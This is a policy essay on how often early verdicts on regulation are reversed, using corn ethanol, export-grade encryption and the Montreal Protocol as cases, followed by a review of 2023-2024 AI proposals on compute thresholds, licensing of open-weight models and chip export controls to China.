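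Holland Michel accepts that policy for a new technology has to start from guesses, and that some guesses are useful. Assuming that any AI system may be biased, for example, reminds officials to check for bias. But governments can repeat a guess so often that it looks like a finding. The powerful groups that benefit from it have little reason to question it, and people with less influence who do question it get little attention. By the time officials write binding rules, they may treat the guess as settled. Holland Michel warns that any assumption can become "harmful dogma" in this way if people don't keep it open to challenge.

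One result is that officials stop comparing AI with the alternatives. Poland's 2020 AI policy proposed requiring AI-based solutions in other publicly funded strategic investments. Holland Michel points out that a project that used AI would then take priority over one that didn't. Ireland's strategy balanced the potential of risk-scoring software in bail and sentencing decisions against its implications for human rights. Holland Michel objects that this gives hoped-for benefits the same weight as amply proven harms.

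Shared assumptions also make different studies less independent. If ten institutes all start from the premise that their country is in a race, an official learns little more from their agreement on a subsidy than from a single report. None of the institutes is likely to find a crucial consideration that contradicts the premise.

Holland Michel countered the claim that AI is intelligent by describing the technology as inherently limited and able to imitate only narrow facets of human intelligence in narrow tasks. This poorly describes the AI agents behind the break-ins of summer 2026. He did write that AI would some day succeed where it was failing, and that breakthroughs might be close. But a government that built its rules on his counterpoint in 2023 would have needed to rethink them within about three years, so sceptical assumptions need rechecking as much as enthusiastic ones.

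### Proposals not to regulate

Most of this applies equally to advice against regulation. An adviser who compares ten ways to deregulate and picks the most promising will overestimate it too. A brief case for leaving a technology alone can also omit responses, such as competitors cutting back on safety tests to keep up with each other, or a legislature hurriedly passing a much harsher law after an accident.

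In an old industry, decades of accident records show roughly what will happen if nothing changes, so the uncertainty is mostly about the proposed changes. For a new technology, the future without a rule is about as hard to predict as the future with one. An analyst who underestimates the harm an unregulated technology will do undervalues every rule that would reduce that harm, and comparing more rules won't reveal the mistake.

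The unilateralist's curse applies equally when one party can block an action, a case Bostrom and colleagues call spoiling. If a policy is worth +1 and any one of ten parties can block it, the chance that at least one mistakenly does so is again 82%. The curse therefore leads to too much action when one party is enough to start something, and too little when one party is enough to stop it. Anyone can publish a recommendation, so bad advice is plentiful. Passing a law usually takes the agreement of many people, which stops some of the bad advice and some of the good. Under Wassenaar's consensus rule, for example, any member could have blocked the flawed definition in 2013, and any member could block its repair in 2016.

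The bias therefore favours whatever proposal an analyst has set out to assess, whether a licensing scheme or a ten-year ban on state AI laws. Opponents of regulation need a further argument to treat doubt as a reason to do nothing. They could argue that a mistaken rule is harder to correct than a mistaken delay, but that depends on how quickly the technology becomes hard to change.

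## How often closer study has reversed the verdict

If advisers tend to overestimate the policies they recommend, some of those policies will do harm, but no one can work out how many from theory. Older policies are a better guide because researchers have had decades to study them. The American biofuel mandates are among the best-documented cases in which researchers came to suspect that a policy was worsening one of the problems it was meant to solve.

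### Corn ethanol

In 2005, the US Congress first required fuel companies to use biofuels, under the Renewable Fuel Standard, and it greatly expanded the requirement in 2007. Supporters wanted less dependence on foreign oil, more income for farmers, and lower emissions. Most of the fuel has been corn ethanol.

Analysts at the time usually counted ethanol's emissions from the cornfield to the exhaust pipe. Growing corn, refining it and burning the ethanol releases about 135 grams of greenhouse gases per megajoule of energy, compared with 92 for gasoline. But corn absorbs carbon dioxide as it grows, so analysts subtracted 62 grams. That left about 74 grams, 20% less than gasoline.

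Searchinger, Heimlich and colleagues (2008), in *Use of U.S. Croplands for Biofuels Increases Greenhouse Gases*, objected that earlier studies counted the carbon benefit of using land for fuel but not the emissions it causes. They used a model of world agriculture to estimate what would happen if American ethanol production rose by 56 billion litres a year. The extra ethanol would use the corn from 12.8 million hectares. A by-product of ethanol would replace about a third of the lost animal feed, and higher prices would make people eat slightly less meat. But American corn exports would fall by 62%, and farmers around the world would plough up forest and grassland to fill most of the gap. They estimated that this would create 10.8 million hectares of new cropland, and that converting each hectare would release an average of 351 tonnes of greenhouse gases.

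Spread over 30 years, those releases add 104 grams per megajoule, which puts ethanol's emissions 93% above gasoline's. Clearing the land releases 104 × 30 = 3,120 grams for each megajoule of yearly production. Ethanol saves a little under 19 grams a year, so Searchinger and colleagues calculated that it would take 167 years to offset the releases.

Their article appeared online on 7 February 2008, seven weeks after President George W. Bush signed the expansion, but the omission was already known. According to Searchinger and colleagues, many earlier studies had mentioned land-use change but left it out because it was hard to quantify. Wang and Haq (2008), in *Letter to Science*, replied that analysts had been exploring the subject since the early 1990s. The 2007 law also required the EPA to count significant emissions from land-use change when it decided which fuels qualified. But the same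 law set the yearly volumes and exempted existing ethanol plants from the test. The mandate was therefore premature in the strict sense, because Congress fixed the volumes before the EPA had done an analysis that Congress considered necessary.

In 2010 the EPA reversed the verdict again. It estimated that land-use change would add only 26 grams, and that by 2022 corn ethanol's emissions would be 21% lower than gasoline's, enough to meet the 20% reduction the law required.

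Lark, Hendricks and colleagues (2022), in *Environmental outcomes of the US Renewable Fuel Standard*, compared changes in American farmland between 2008 and 2016 with an estimate of what would have happened under the smaller 2005 mandate. They estimated that expanding the mandate raised corn prices by about 31%, with a plausible range of 5% to 70%, and added 2.1 million hectares of cropland. The EPA had expected land-use change within the United States to lower emissions by 3.8 grams per megajoule, but Lark and colleagues found that it raised them by 38.7 grams, including nitrous oxide from extra fertiliser. They then put their domestic figure into three existing accounts of ethanol's emissions, from the EPA, California's air regulator and GREET, a model kept by Argonne National Laboratory.

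| Analysis | Land-use change (grams per megajoule) | Ethanol compared with gasoline |
|---|---|---|
| GREET, as used in 2008 | not counted | −20% |
| Searchinger and colleagues | 104 | +93% |
| EPA, 2010 | 26 | −21% |
| California, 2019 | 20 | −24% |
| GREET, 2020 | 7 | −42% |
| Lark and colleagues, in the EPA's account | 69 | +24% |
| Lark and colleagues, in California's account | 54 | +12.5% |
| Lark and colleagues, in GREET | 44 | −3% |

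Lark and colleagues emphasized the 24% figure, but whether ethanol comes out better or worse than gasoline depends on which earlier analysis they started from. They recommended a full reanalysis instead of replacing only parts of earlier ones, as they had done. They also considered their results a lower bound because they had not re-estimated land clearing abroad.

The Renewable Fuels Association, the ethanol industry's trade group, replied on the day of publication. In its *Preliminary Rebuttal to PNAS Report* (2022), it complained of cherry-picked data and noted that the National Wildlife Federation had paid for the research. In *The sobering truth about corn ethanol*, Hill accepted the findings, but he was not a neutral judge, since he had co-written a 2008 paper on the carbon released by clearing land for biofuels.

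The US Department of Agriculture (USDA) made a more specific objection in its *Review of Recent PNAS Publication on GHG Impacts of Corn Ethanol* (2022). Much of the converted land had been in a federal programme that pays farmers to leave fields uncultivated, usually for 10 to 15 years. Lark and colleagues' totals imply that each converted acre lost 72.7 tonnes of carbon dioxide. To lose that much after 15 years out of cultivation, an acre would have had to store 4.85 tonnes a year, about twelve times the rate the USDA uses. The USDA conceded that some of the land had been uncultivated for longer and that other researchers consider its rate too low. It also repeated a criticism by Taheripour and colleagues that Lark's group had counted the nitrous oxide twice.

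If the USDA is right on both points, the carbon loss is a tenth of what Lark and colleagues estimated and the nitrous oxide is left out of the calculation. In the EPA's account, ethanol's emissions would then be about 14% lower than gasoline's, short of the required 20%. They could reach 20% there only if land-use change within the United States lowered emissions. In GREET, which assumes much less clearing abroad, the same corrections would leave ethanol's emissions about 41% lower. The USDA has an interest in corn growers' incomes, but the calculation shows how much the result depends on clearing abroad, which neither side in this dispute had measured.

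The mandate's other environmental effects are less disputed. Lark and colleagues estimated that it increased nitrate leaching from farmland by 5.3% and soil erosion by 4.7%. EPA's *Biofuels and the Environment* (2025), a report to Congress, concludes that the mandate raised biofuel use modestly and so had a "modest negative effect on the environment". Tom Vilsack, then the agriculture secretary, objected that the EPA had not examined greenhouse gases, according to EHS Daily Advisor.

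In *Renewable Fuel Standard (RFS) Program* (2026), EPA set the mandate's total volumes for 2026 and 2027 more than 15% above those for 2023 to 2025 and kept the implied 15 billion gallons of conventional biofuel, mostly corn ethanol. It put a monetary value only on costs and energy security, and said it could not compare all the effects numerically. The verdict on the mandate's climate effects has reversed at least once, but nobody has established that the policy as a whole does more harm than good. Whether it does depends partly on how much energy security and farm incomes are worth.

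### Export-grade encryption

In the early 1990s American law treated strong encryption as a munition, and software companies needed a licence to sell it abroad. From 1992 the government readily approved products with 40-bit keys. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values, few enough for an intelligence agency to try them all. Browser makers therefore sold a version with weaker encryption abroad than at home.

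Officials focused on how export controls on encryption helped the National Security Agency keep reading foreign messages, while critics pointed to lost sales and poor security for foreign customers. In 1995 a French researcher broke a message encrypted with the export version of the Netscape browser in about eight days, using computers he had access to at work. In 1996 a National Research Council committee, formed at Congress's request, recommended that the government relax the controls gradually. The government largely gave them up in January 2000, partly because foreign companies were selling strong encryption anyway.

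Neither side seems to have considered how the weak ciphers would affect Americans after the rules were gone. Strong American software had to communicate with weak foreign software, so developers built both kinds of encryption into the same products, and many never removed the weak kind. In March 2015 researchers disclosed a flaw called FREAK, and in May another called Logjam. Both allowed an attacker who controlled part of a network to force a connection to use export-grade encryption, even when both ends supported much stronger encryption. More than a third of websites with trusted security certificates were initially vulnerable to FREAK, including the NSA's.

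The general danger was foreseeable. In 1996 the cryptographers David Wagner and Bruce Schneier described how an attacker could force an early version of the web's encryption protocol to use a weaker cipher. An adviser who asked them about the export rules might have learned that a deliberately weak option endangers everyone whose software includes it.

It is harder to say that the verdict on the encryption export controls reversed. The intelligence gains are secret, so outsiders can't weigh them against the harm. Researchers found FREAK and Logjam by studying the software, and no large theft using either is publicly known. Software developers also share the blame, since they had fifteen years to remove the weak ciphers. The case is good evidence that a policy can cause harm that nobody counted and that the harm can outlast the policy, but it is weaker evidence that the original decision was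 wrong on balance.

### The Montreal Protocol

Twenty-four countries and the European Economic Community signed the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987 to protect the ozone layer, which absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. They agreed to freeze their use of halons, which are used in fire extinguishers, and by 1998 to halve their use of the main chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans.

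The science was uncertain. Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland had proposed in 1974 that CFCs destroy ozone, but estimates of the damage kept changing. In 1979 the US National Academy of Sciences put the eventual loss of ozone at about 16%. It lowered that estimate to 5 to 9% in 1982 and to 2 to 4% in 1984. In 1985 British scientists reported a large seasonal hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, which the models had not predicted. Some researchers blamed CFCs, while others suspected air currents or solar activity. Aircraft were still collecting the measurements that would implicate chlorine from CFCs when the negotiators met, and the first results became public two weeks after the signing.

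Later evidence mostly led governments to tighten the Montreal Protocol. In 1990 its members agreed to phase out the main CFCs by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the date for richer countries forward to 1996. They could act quickly because the treaty required regular scientific reviews and allowed a large majority to tighten existing limits without a new round of ratification. A UN-backed assessment published in January 2023 projected that the ozone layer would return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world and about 2066 over Antarctica.

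The treaty also led manufacturers to replace some CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons, which spare the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases. In 2016 its members agreed to reduce those too. This side effect did not reverse the verdict on the treaty, because CFCs also warm the climate, usually more strongly.

The 1979 and 1984 estimates differed by a factor of at least four, but both implied that CFCs did harm, and nobody had a serious argument that cutting them would damage the ozone layer. An adviser in 1987 could therefore be fairly confident that the treaty would do some good, even while unsure how much. The biofuel estimates, by contrast, ranged from net benefit to net harm as soon as analysts counted land-use change.

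The Montreal Protocol is also a poor example of hasty advice succeeding. Scientists had studied the problem for thirteen years before governments signed the treaty, and the United States had banned most CFC spray cans in 1978. Governments acted without proof of the damage, but they already had the analysis that could have shown whether the treaty would be harmful.

### Why the cases don't add up to a rate

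These cases can't show how often early verdicts are reversed, because people remember policies for being unusual. Suppose governments adopt 1,000 early policies and later study would reverse the verdict on 50 of them, or 5%. Historians and journalists write about 60% of the reversals but only 2% of the policies that worked as expected. A reader who collects all of this writing will find 30 reversals and 19 successes, and may conclude that most early verdicts are reversed. If the true rate were 20% and coverage stayed the same, reversals would make up 88% of the cases the reader found.

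The bias can also go in the opposite direction, as with the California Report's cases of governments that did too little. Some verdicts that closer study would reverse never reach any list because nobody does the study. Lark and colleagues used several kinds of data on US land use to study the biofuel mandate, but nobody collects comparable data on the bug reports that researchers decide not to send.

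Even with a complete list, nobody can observe what would have happened without each policy. Lark and colleagues had to estimate how much ethanol the industry would have made under the 2005 mandate, without its later expansion. If companies would have blended much of the extra ethanol anyway, because it raises gasoline's octane rating, the expansion deserves less of both the credit and the blame. The USDA made this objection too, and the EPA's 2025 finding of a modest effect gives it some support. Estimates of the Montreal Protocol's effect also rely on models of a world that kept using CFCs.

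### Reviews of predicted costs and benefits

A more systematic approach is to compare the government's predictions with what happened across a set of regulations, as Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson (2000) did for environmental and workplace safety rules in *On the accuracy of regulatory cost estimates*. The first version of their study (1999) covered 25 rules, most of them American. It counted a prediction as accurate if the actual cost fell within the prediction's stated margin or if the prediction was within 25% of the actual cost. The predicted total cost was too high for 12 rules and too low for 6.

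Harrington and colleagues did not sample rules at random, but asked more than 50 experts and searched the literature for rules with detailed cost estimates from both before and after. Several experts recommended rules that they believed had proved cheaper or more expensive than expected, but detailed figures could not be found for some of them. Agencies have little reason to produce such figures, since checking old predictions costs money and the results may embarrass them.

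Simpson's *Do Regulators Overestimate the Costs of Regulation?* (2011) examined ten surveys of this kind, including the 2000 version of Harrington and colleagues' study, which had grown to 28 rules. The largest survey, by the US Office of Management and Budget, drew on some of the same case studies. All ten found predictions too high more often than too low. Resources for the Future, an American research institute, has since sponsored 34 retrospective reviews. According to the Cato Institute's *Presume Much*, 22 of them compared predicted with actual benefits. Cato generally opposes regulation, so it had a reason to highlight the failures.

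| Review | What it checked | Predictions | Too high | Too low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harrington and colleagues, 1999 | Total costs | 25 | 12 | 6 |
| Office of Management and Budget, 2005 | Costs | 40 | 16 | 12 |
| MacLeod and colleagues, 2006 (UK) | Costs | 8 | 5 | 2 |
| Resources for the Future | Benefits | 22 | 10 | 6 |

Simpson doubted that even the direction of the error was clear. Suppose regulators predict that each of ten rules will cost $100 million, and nine turn out to cost $80 million and one $280 million. The predictions are right on average but too high nine times out of ten. Averaging the ratios of predicted to actual costs is also misleading. If a prediction of 100 is followed by actual costs of 50 and 150 equally often, the ratios are 2 and 0.67, which average 1.33 even though the prediction is right on average. Simpson found only 18 pairs of figures suitable for a better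 test. He could not rule out that the predictions were unbiased, and was more worried that they were inaccurate.

All of these reviews measure errors in the predicted size of a rule's benefits or costs. Such an error reverses the verdict only if it is larger than the difference between the two. If regulators expect a rule to bring $300 million in benefits and cost $100 million, the cost could double and the rule would still be worth having. If they expect only $110 million in benefits, a 15% increase in the cost would reverse the verdict. The counts in these reviews do not show how many rules had such small margins.

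Harrington and colleagues found that regulators often overestimated total costs because rules reduced pollution by less than expected, for example when some firms did not comply. This common error can hardly reverse the verdict, because the benefits shrink too. If a rule with expected benefit *b* and expected cost *c* achieves a share *q* of its expected effect, its net value is roughly *q* × (*b* − *c*), which has the same sign as *b* − *c*.

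A bigger limitation is that the reviews could not have caught the kind of error made in the biofuel case. To make fair comparisons, Harrington and colleagues matched estimates that covered the same kinds of cost. They also left out indirect costs, such as discouraged investment, because they could not get figures for individual rules. A similar review of corn ethanol might have found that the EPA had predicted refining costs very accurately, but missed the effect on forests. Omissions also occur in ordinary regulation. Harrington and colleagues cite work by Fraas and Lutter, who found that the EPA had left batteries and fluorescent lamps out of its cost estimates for three of five hazardous waste rules. A later rule exempted this waste and saved an estimated $200 million.

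The reviews also exclude proposals that governments rejected. If regulators overestimate costs, they have probably rejected some rules that would have done good, and those decisions would count as reversals in the opposite direction.

### What a measurement would take

The evidence shows that some early verdicts are reversed, but not whether the share is closer to 5% or 50%. Predictions about adopted rules are often wrong by a quarter or more. In the Office of Management and Budget's sample, 28 of 40 cost predictions were inaccurate. A reversal rate for these rules would not apply directly to early advice on a new technology. Agencies usually study a major rule at length and collect public comments before they adopt it, so a two-week policy brief is likely to be wrong more often.

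To measure the rate, researchers would first need a list of proposals not chosen for their outcomes, such as every AI policy recommendation that a group of think tanks published in a given year. They would record each verdict and the effects considered in reaching it, then draw a random sample that included rejected proposals. Five or ten years later, other analysts would reassess the policies and look for effects that the first study had left out. The comparison would be easiest where some states had adopted a policy and similar states had not. If the true rate were 10%, a sample of 200 would measure it to within about four percentage points.

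The second assessment can also be wrong. Suppose the true reversal rate is 5%, but the later analysts get the sign of a policy's effect wrong 10% of the time. They will report reversals in 0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1 = 14% of cases, nearly three times the true rate. Researchers could reduce this problem by having two teams assess each policy independently and by allowing "unclear" as an answer. "Unclear" would probably be the right answer today for the climate effects of corn ethanol.

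An institute could run a smaller, much quicker study by picking 100 proposals at random, asking its analysts for a written verdict after two days, and asking different analysts for another after two months. It would learn how often the extra time changes its advice, though not which verdicts were right.

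## AI proposals of 2023 and 2024 after later scrutiny

Nobody has reassessed a random sample of early AI proposals, but several prominent ones from 2023 and 2024 are now old enough to compare with what has happened since. Two or three years is enough time to tell which models a rule would have covered and whether its technical assumptions held, but not whether it would have prevented a catastrophe.

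### Where 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ came from

Compute thresholds rely on the fact that AI models trained with more computation tend to be more capable. Training a language model takes roughly 6 × *N* × *D* operations (FLOP), where *N* is the number of parameters (the model's adjustable values) and *D* is the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which comes to about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

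Article 51 of the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. According to the European Commission's guidelines, reproduced by PPC Land (2025), the law presumes such a model poses systemic risk. President Biden's executive order of October 2023, since revoked, required developers to report to the government on models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. California's SB 53 uses the same threshold, though most of its duties also depend on the developer's revenue (Carnegie Endowment, 2025).

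Neither the EU's compute threshold nor the American one came from research on danger, and Bommasani and colleagues objected to them for that reason. The research institute Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the EU's threshold was just below the compute used for the best-known model of 2023, and the American threshold was almost five times that amount. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) write in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that most supporters of SB 1047, which also used 10²⁶ FLOP, defended the figure as a rough way to catch the generation after GPT-4. IEEE Spectrum described the thresholds as in one sense a good-faith effort to avoid overregulating, since few existing models would meet them.

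### Whether to raise the line or lower it

By mid-2025 Epoch AI had identified 33 models at or above 10²⁵ FLOP, and another 22 that might be. It estimated that only two exceeded 10²⁶ FLOP, xAI's Grok-3 and, speculatively, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027 (plausible range 10 to 80), and more than 200 by 2030. GovAI's *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* projected between 103 and 306 models above the EU's 10²⁵ FLOP threshold by the end of 2028.

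The rule would then cover many ordinary models, although it was written for a few exceptional ones. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that France and Germany pushed to raise the EU's threshold to ease the burden on local firms. Experts including Yoshua Bengio supported revising it and letting developers rebut the presumption. Article 51 already obliges the Commission to update the threshold when necessary. But *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that in April 2026, four months before the rules became enforceable, the Commission had not committed to an update.

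Falling compute requirements are also a reason to lower the threshold. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 every year. Even at the slowest rate, a capability that took 10²⁵ FLOP in 2023 would take about 4 × 10²³ three years later. DeepSeek's V3, a leading model of December 2024, took roughly 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a third of the EU's threshold. If a capability is dangerous, the threshold has to fall as the compute needed for it falls, and at some point a small, unmonitored cluster will be enough to train the model.

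A government that wants to watch the most advanced models has to raise its compute threshold as developers use more compute, while one that wants to keep a particular dangerous capability out of general reach has to lower the threshold as methods improve. In 2023 few people needed to choose between these aims, because the most advanced models were also the only plausible candidates for serious danger. People who draft international agreements still disagree widely about where to set the threshold. The bans listed in *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) start anywhere from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP.

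### Compute that the thresholds don't count

OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, works through a problem at length before it answers. The same model does better on many tasks with more time, so its capability depends partly on *inference*, the computation a model performs in use. *Beyond Training* (2026) compared the existing threshold regimes and found that none ties a duty to inference. OpenAI also released o1-mini, a much smaller model that could beat many leading models at mathematics and coding. Ball and Ramakrishnan think it almost certainly fell below 10²⁶ FLOP, and Epoch AI thinks it was probably below 10²⁵.

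Developers can also get more from less training if they train a small model on a larger one's outputs (distillation) or adapt a finished model (fine-tuning). According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the compute used for the original training.

Counting the compute has also become harder. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether a developer should include the compute that generated artificial training data, or count a failed run that it restarted from an earlier point. Outsiders can't easily check the developer's count. When Epoch AI estimated training compute from test scores, its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. It estimated 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP for the Chinese model Qwen-2.5 72B, but the true figure was 7.9 × 10²⁴. A regulator using this method would have placed the model above the EU's threshold when it was actually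 below it.

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* probably contains the best defence of compute thresholds. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell accept that compute can be a poor proxy for risk, but think there may be no other workable proxy until government agencies can evaluate AI systems well themselves. They would accept an imprecise threshold for registration, but say governments would need to compare costs and benefits carefully, and have a way to adjust the criteria, for rules that stop developers from releasing models.

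This defence works better against the complaint that thresholds cover too many models than against the complaint that they miss some. A government that relies on the register may not know that o1-mini exists. The case for thresholds is therefore weaker than it was in 2023, but they are still useful because they identify most of the largest models with little effort and before training is complete. They are a poor basis for bans.

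Better analysis at the time could have found much of this. Article 51 itself named algorithmic progress as a reason to update the compute threshold. Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson had published an analysis of the trade-off between training and inference in July 2023, five months before EU negotiators agreed on the act. Nobody could have predicted from their analysis how quickly the whole industry would adopt o1's approach.

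### Regulating the company instead

Ball and Ramakrishnan would apply rules to large AI developers, whichever models they make. A law might cover any company that spends more than a set amount a year on AI research or compute. OpenAI's duties would then extend to o1-mini and to matters that have little to do with any one model, such as protecting algorithmic secrets or guarding against sabotage by employees. They count only five to ten relevant American firms, and they point out that the United States already regulates banks and insurers as companies because their products change quickly.

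The measure used to decide which companies a law covers matters a lot. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill of 2026, explains that an earlier draft used revenue alone. Under that draft, a laboratory with ample investment but no sales could have trained the most advanced models without any obligations to the government. The new bill fixed this by applying its basic duties to anyone who exceeds a compute threshold. It also added a test based on spending, which is closer to what Ball and Ramakrishnan had proposed.

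LawAI's *Comments on the Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* favor compute thresholds for now, combined with other measures, and say that any threshold will become obsolete. A spending test misses a small company that makes a dangerous model cheaply or modifies someone else's. Lawmakers seem to be settling on a combination of compute and spending tests, which is sensible because the two fail in different cases.

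### Licences and models that anyone can download

Some groups wanted much more than registration. Their proposals would have required a government licence for fairly ordinary language models, or made it impossible to release them as *open-weight models*, whose parameters anyone can download. Their concern was serious, because a developer can't recall a model once people have copied it, and users can remove its safeguards.

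The Center for AI Policy (2023), a new lobbying group in Washington, proposed a federal authority that would license frontier AI. A model would have counted as frontier AI if it met any one of several criteria, including a score of 70% on MMLU (a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects) and training on a trillion tokens. The group was confident that its proposals would not impede the vast majority of AI developers.

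Commenters on the forum LessWrong replied that nearly every open language model of the previous six months met the data criterion, including Llama 2, Falcon and StarCoder. One searched the sharing site Hugging Face for Llama 2 and got 3,276 results, mostly versions that other people had adapted. In the same discussion, the Center dropped the data criterion, promised to exempt existing open models, and said it would move towards requiring developers of less capable systems only to submit reports. It kept the 70% threshold, which it had set just above Llama 2's score of 68.9%. It conceded that current models probably could not cause a catastrophe, but it wanted the authority to be able to say no well before a model could.

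The forum user 1a3orn, who had taken part in that discussion, collected similar proposals in a January 2024 post republished by Ben's Bites (2024). The Center for AI Safety, a separate research organisation, had suggested strict duties for models trained with more than 10²³ FLOP. The Future Society, a think tank, wanted providers to be able to withdraw models they had already released, which is impossible once people have downloaded the parameters. The campaign group PauseAI proposed the lowest threshold, requiring approval for training runs above, for example, one billion parameters, when the smallest Llama 2 model has seven billion.

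| Proposal | Lowest triggers | Main consequence | Open model it would have covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| PauseAI | 1 billion parameters | Approval before training | All Llama 2 models |
| Center for AI Safety | 10²³ FLOP or 70% on MMLU | Duties that 1a3orn considered a ban on open release | Llama 2 70B |
| The Future Society | 10²³ FLOP or 68% on MMLU | Ability to withdraw the model | Llama 2 70B |
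| Center for AI Policy, 2023 | 1 trillion tokens or 70% on MMLU | Federal licence | Llama 2, Falcon, StarCoder |
| Center for AI Policy, by January 2024 | 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP or 85% on MMLU | No open release | Falcon 180B |
| Center for AI Policy, April 2024 | 10²⁴ FLOP | Registration and monthly tests | Llama 3 70B |

The last row is the Center's model bill, which Zvi Mowshowitz (2024) read clause by clause in *RTFB*. A developer training a model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP would have had to register its training plan, test the model every month and stop if it scored 80% on any of the specified benchmarks. More dangerous models needed separate permits for hardware, training, possessing the parameters and deployment. Officials would have scored each application partly on whether the developer could trace users and shut the model down. Mowshowitz concluded that no open-weight model in the high-risk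 category could pass this test. He thought that was right for dangerous models and supported most of the bill's core ideas, but he considered 10²⁴ FLOP too low. Llama 3 70B, which Meta released nine days after the Center published the bill, took about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train.

A year later, the Center for AI Policy (2025) proposed a new bill that exempted developers who spend less than $1 billion on training. This was far narrower than its earlier rule, which would have covered StarCoder. The announcement stressed innovation and did not explain the change, so the Center may have changed its mind about the risk or only about what Congress would accept. The reason for its 2023 concession on the data criterion is clearer, because the Center said that commenters had persuaded it.

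### What the open models did

Nobody has publicly traced a catastrophe to Llama 2, Falcon 180B or Llama 3. Jeffrey Ladish, who had called on the government to stop the release of Llama 2, thought it more likely to cause over $1 billion in damage than under $1 million. No known estimate supports the higher figure, but nobody has measured the damage carefully, and fraud victims can rarely tell which model wrote the message. 1a3orn credits Llama 2 with thousands of adapted versions and much safety research, some of which requires direct access to a model's parameters.

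The best evidence of harm comes from image generators, which most of these proposals did not target. Offenders have used open ones to make sexual images of children. According to Epoch AI, training Stable Diffusion 3, a 2024 image model, reportedly took less than 10²³ FLOP, which is below every compute threshold in the table.

Open language models have also become more worrying as they have improved. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* puts the best of them only about 15% behind closed systems and reports that Hugging Face hosts thousands of versions with the safeguards deliberately removed. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* reports that Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI asked one such version of a Chinese model how to make poliovirus to start a pandemic, and it answered. This shows that the safeguards were gone, but not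 that the instructions would work or that they went beyond what a search engine could find.

The specific 2023 thresholds therefore look wrong even by the Center's own standards, since they would have burdened thousands of developers over models it thought were probably harmless. The Center had consulted outside experts before it launched, but apparently nobody had compared the criteria with the list of popular open models, which would have revealed the problem in a few hours. As with the intrusion-software definition, the people affected found the error almost as soon as they read the text.

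The idea of limiting open release at some level of danger still stands, and the evidence for it is somewhat stronger than in 2023. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) raised a good objection, that if only a few organisations have full access to very capable models, they could become more powerful than any state. Limits may also delay wider access only briefly. MIRI (2024), a research institute that is very worried about advanced AI, told the US government that falling costs will let more and more people train such models from scratch. The government's telecommunications agency, NTIA, recommended in 2024 that officials first collect evidence on open models, then compare it with set indicators of risk, and only then decide whether to restrict them.

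The proposal to license AI models lost support faster than the arguments for it weakened. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked the Senate in May 2023 for an agency that would license the most capable models. Two years later he told senators that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous for American leadership in AI. Competition with China may have changed his mind, but OpenAI also had many more products to release by then. The American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* describes a 2026 federal draft that would require companies to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and have licensed auditors review their compliance, but would not make them wait for government approval. No American government has tried licensing general AI models, so there is no record of how it would work.

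### Chip export controls on China

The dispute over chips concerns a policy the United States did adopt. On 7 October 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security restricted sales to China of the most powerful AI chips and equipment for making advanced chips. Its stated aim was to keep China from using them for advanced weapons and human rights abuses.

The first version had an avoidable flaw. It covered only chips that both calculated very fast and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Within about a month Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, was offering Chinese customers the A800, which had slower connections, and it later added the H800. The Bureau tightened the rule in October 2023. Chip designers could have predicted the workaround, so more consultation would probably have fixed the wording.

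It is much harder to judge whether the controls work overall. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, American-designed chips that the first rule allowed, so its success is weaker evidence that the controls failed than many people claim. Its engineers also had to write special software to cope with the chips' slower connections. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in July 2024 that the bans on advanced chips were the company's problem and that money never had been. His statement is good evidence that the controls slowed at least one leading developer, since he had little reason to flatter American policy.

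Supply figures support the same conclusion. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei, China's main designer of AI chips, could make at most 200,000 of them that year, while Nvidia was selling millions worldwide. Kessler was defending his agency's policy, but he also warned Congress not to take much comfort from the number.

The best evidence against the controls is Nvidia's loss of customers in China. In May 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the controls a failure and said that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to 50% in about four years. He argued that the controls had given Chinese rivals the drive and the government support to develop faster. Huang wanted the sales back, but a Chinese company that can't buy Nvidia's best chips does have to buy from somebody else, and its orders help pay for Huawei's next design.

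Beijing's behaviour supports Huang to some extent. In the summer of 2025, when Washington again allowed sales of the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip, Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying it. In January 2026 the Bureau began to consider licences for a stronger chip, the H200, case by case. But China had already set ambitious targets in 2015 for making its own chips, and Huawei had been under American restrictions since 2019. Some of the substitution would have happened without the 2022 rule, though nobody knows how much.

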